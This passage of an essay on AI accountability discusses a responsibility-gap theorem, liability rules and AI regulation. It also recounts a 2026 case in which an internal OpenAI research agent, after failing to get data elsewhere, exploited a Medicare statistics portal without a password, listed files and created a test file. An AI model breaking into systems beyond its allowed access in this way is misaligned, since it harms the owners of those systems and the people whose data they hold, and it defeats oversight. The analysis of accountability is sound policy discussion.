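Elish's cases show how an operator can end up being blamed, but not how often this happens. Some operators do deserve blame. If the screen showed the director a warning that the supplier's bank account had changed the day before, and she had time to call the supplier but didn't, it is fair to blame her.

### The Accountability Horizon

A more radical objection is that there may be no fair way to assign responsibility, however well the company prepares its staff. Philosophers have discussed this "responsibility gap" since Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. Some, such as Peter Königs, doubt that the gap is a real problem.

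Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that the gap exists under certain conditions. They require any fair division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

1. Only people or agents that helped cause an outcome can be responsible for it.
2. Nobody's share of the responsibility can exceed their ability to foresee the outcome.
3. At least one person or agent has a share above some minimum.
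4. All the shares add up to 100 percent.

The theorem applies to a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, an agent proposes a trade, a trader reacts, and the agent changes its next proposal in response. The theorem covers outcomes that only the members of the loop affect. It assumes that their reactions to one another eventually settle down, and that an agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would want and what the agent chooses independently.

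The result depends on how autonomous the agents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of an agent's actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of its beliefs that can't be inferred from the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop, and n the number of members. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that each member can foresee the outcome with a probability of at most 1 − Λ, so by the second condition:

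Total responsibility the members can bear ≤ n × (1 − Λ)

The fourth condition requires the total to be 1. That is impossible when:

Λ > 1 − 1/n

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. In one invented example, a group of trading agents scores 0.70. Each member can then bear at most 30 percent of the responsibility, so the three together can bear at most 90 percent, and nobody can fairly bear the remaining 10 percent. An invented hospital system scores only 0.175, well below the threshold. If people review the agents' output and the agents don't react to the reviewers, there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply.

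### How far the theorem reaches

The factory is probably well below this limit. Suppose the purchasing director would approve 90 percent of the agent's actions. The agent's executive autonomy is then 0.1, so Λ can't exceed 0.1. The smallest possible loop, with one person and one agent, has a threshold of 0.5. An agent could cross it only if its supervisor wouldn't approve more than half of its actions. A company with such an agent should reduce the agent's autonomy before deciding how to divide the blame.

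The second condition is also hard to accept. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend might have a 1 percent chance of causing a crash. If she did crash, this condition would limit her share of the responsibility to 1 percent, and no one might be responsible for the rest, even though no AI was involved. Most people would hold her fully responsible because she took a risk she had no right to take. The law, too, often asks whether someone could reasonably have foreseen the danger and took proper care.

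The proof that fair divisions exist below the threshold has a related weakness, because it assumes that the members' abilities to foresee the outcome add up to at least 1. The theorem limits how high those abilities can be, but doesn't show that they reach this total. If they add up to less than 1, as in the driving example, the conditions can fail at any level of autonomy.

The formula also makes larger loops easier to govern, because each extra member can bear another share. A loop of ten, for example, has a threshold of 0.9. In a real company, though, adding people often makes it harder to find out who decided what.

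Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and all behaved as predicted. They acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent, because nobody has yet measured agents' autonomy scores in a working company.

They also state that better transparency or auditing can't solve the problem while autonomy stays the same. But under their own definitions, transparency can lower autonomy. Suppose an agent in a loop of three scores 0.9 on both measures, for a product of 0.81. If better records let its supervisor understand more of what it believes, and its epistemic autonomy falls to 0.7, the product drops to 0.63, below the threshold, even though the agent can still take all the same actions. So anyone who accepts the theorem has a reason to improve the director's information.

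### Company liability as a way out

The theorem divides responsibility among individual people and agents, and doesn't cover the liability of the company that employs or runs them. Company liability avoids the theorem's result mainly by dropping its conditions, since it can apply even when the individuals involved didn't have enough foresight. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake that no manager foresaw, and under strict liability a company pays for certain kinds of harm even if it took care.

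One alternative that Tibebu and Shemtaga discuss is joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm, so their shares don't have to add up to 100 percent. Another is to assign responsibility to groups. If the first condition required only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, the impossibility would disappear. But if the group's responsibility couldn't exceed what its members could foresee together, the impossibility would return at a higher level of autonomy. Avoiding it therefore depends on dropping the limit based on foresight, as strict liability does.

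Company liability gets the supplier its money but may do little to change how managers behave. A fine that the company treats as a cost of business won't bother the manager who raised the agent's limit to meet a sales target. A small company may also be unable to pay. It makes sense for the company to pay for the harm and for named people to answer for their decisions, such as how much autonomy to give the agent. The chief executive can answer for that choice even if nobody could have predicted the particular payment that went wrong.

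### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to writing these needs into law. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. It doesn't explicitly require that overseers have enough time, although "support" could include it.

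These duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's credit. They almost certainly don't cover an agent that buys bearings, but they probably cover one that ranks workers for promotion. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, and, for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, to August 2, 2028.

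Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the Act's approach is sound for most systems but may fail for highly autonomous agents in feedback loops with people. A more immediate weakness is that a company could appoint a competent overseer with a stop button and still send her 300 payments a day to review. Whether this breaks the rules may depend on how courts interpret "effective" oversight.

US banks have less specific guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, all bank regulators, issued SR 26-2, guidance on the risks of the models banks use. Joshi and colleagues report that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, but that banks remain responsible for governing systems the guidance doesn't cover. A bank therefore can't treat the exclusion as permission to leave agents ungoverned, but it has no agreed list of checks for agents that it can show it followed.

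Cybersecurity agencies have gone further on technical controls. A joint advisory from US and allied agencies recommends checking each action against policy, because checking only when the agent starts isn't enough. It also calls for a durable record of what an agent did and under whose authority. That record would help the purchasing director explain a payment, but it wouldn't determine who has to compensate the supplier.

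Singapore's 2026 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends limiting an agent's risks through design, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls and giving end users some responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga object that this framework, like others, assumes meaningful accountability is possible but gives no test for when it is. A company could use the drill described earlier as a modest test.

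President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so someone harmed by an agent can't rely on it in court. Its main value may be that auditors can report to a board committee, which doesn't run the agents.

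### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government described the impact as minor, but the news took three months to reach the prime minister's office.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent was an internal model whose task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to make the server follow instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

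Documents released in parliament show how the news travelled:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
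| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face incident. Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but not the next 29, when the company knew about the breach and hadn't told the agency. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles even met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

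The notice went to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and the email sat there for almost 36 hours. The government took another eight days to tell the prime minister's office, partly because officials had classed the incident as low impact. The security chief at Services Australia also told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Some staff at both organisations therefore treated the breach as a technical matter, and neither organisation told the public promptly.

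### Who answered, and what followed

Altman declined to appear at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew in from the United States and apologised.

Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff saw a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. These are plausible reasons for a short delay but weaker ones for waiting 29 days, because OpenAI could have warned the agency about the flaw while it continued to investigate.

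He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it. Accountability therefore depended on the company's willingness to come forward. Similarly, if a factory's agent damages a supplier's system, the supplier might not find out unless the factory reports it. The factory should name one person responsible for telling the supplier, set a deadline such as 24 hours, and require a first notice even if the facts are incomplete.

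OpenAI says it now works this way. Kwon said the company monitors training runs in real time and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. It has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over US$500,000 a day to review past activity.

The company gave an explanation and changed its procedures, but it has faced little legal consequence. Head Topics reports that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the agent broke no current law. But Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which relays the Associated Press, reports that it was unclear whether the agent had broken the law. The second account is safer because there has been no court ruling or police investigation.

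On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). None of this is law yet. The review asks officials to consider a reporting deadline but sets no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

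The review also suggests a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company could commit it by developing an AI model that causes harm without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Many crimes require intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts against its developer's wishes. The proposed offence would depend on the company's precautions instead. The government hasn't yet defined what counts as a reasonable step.
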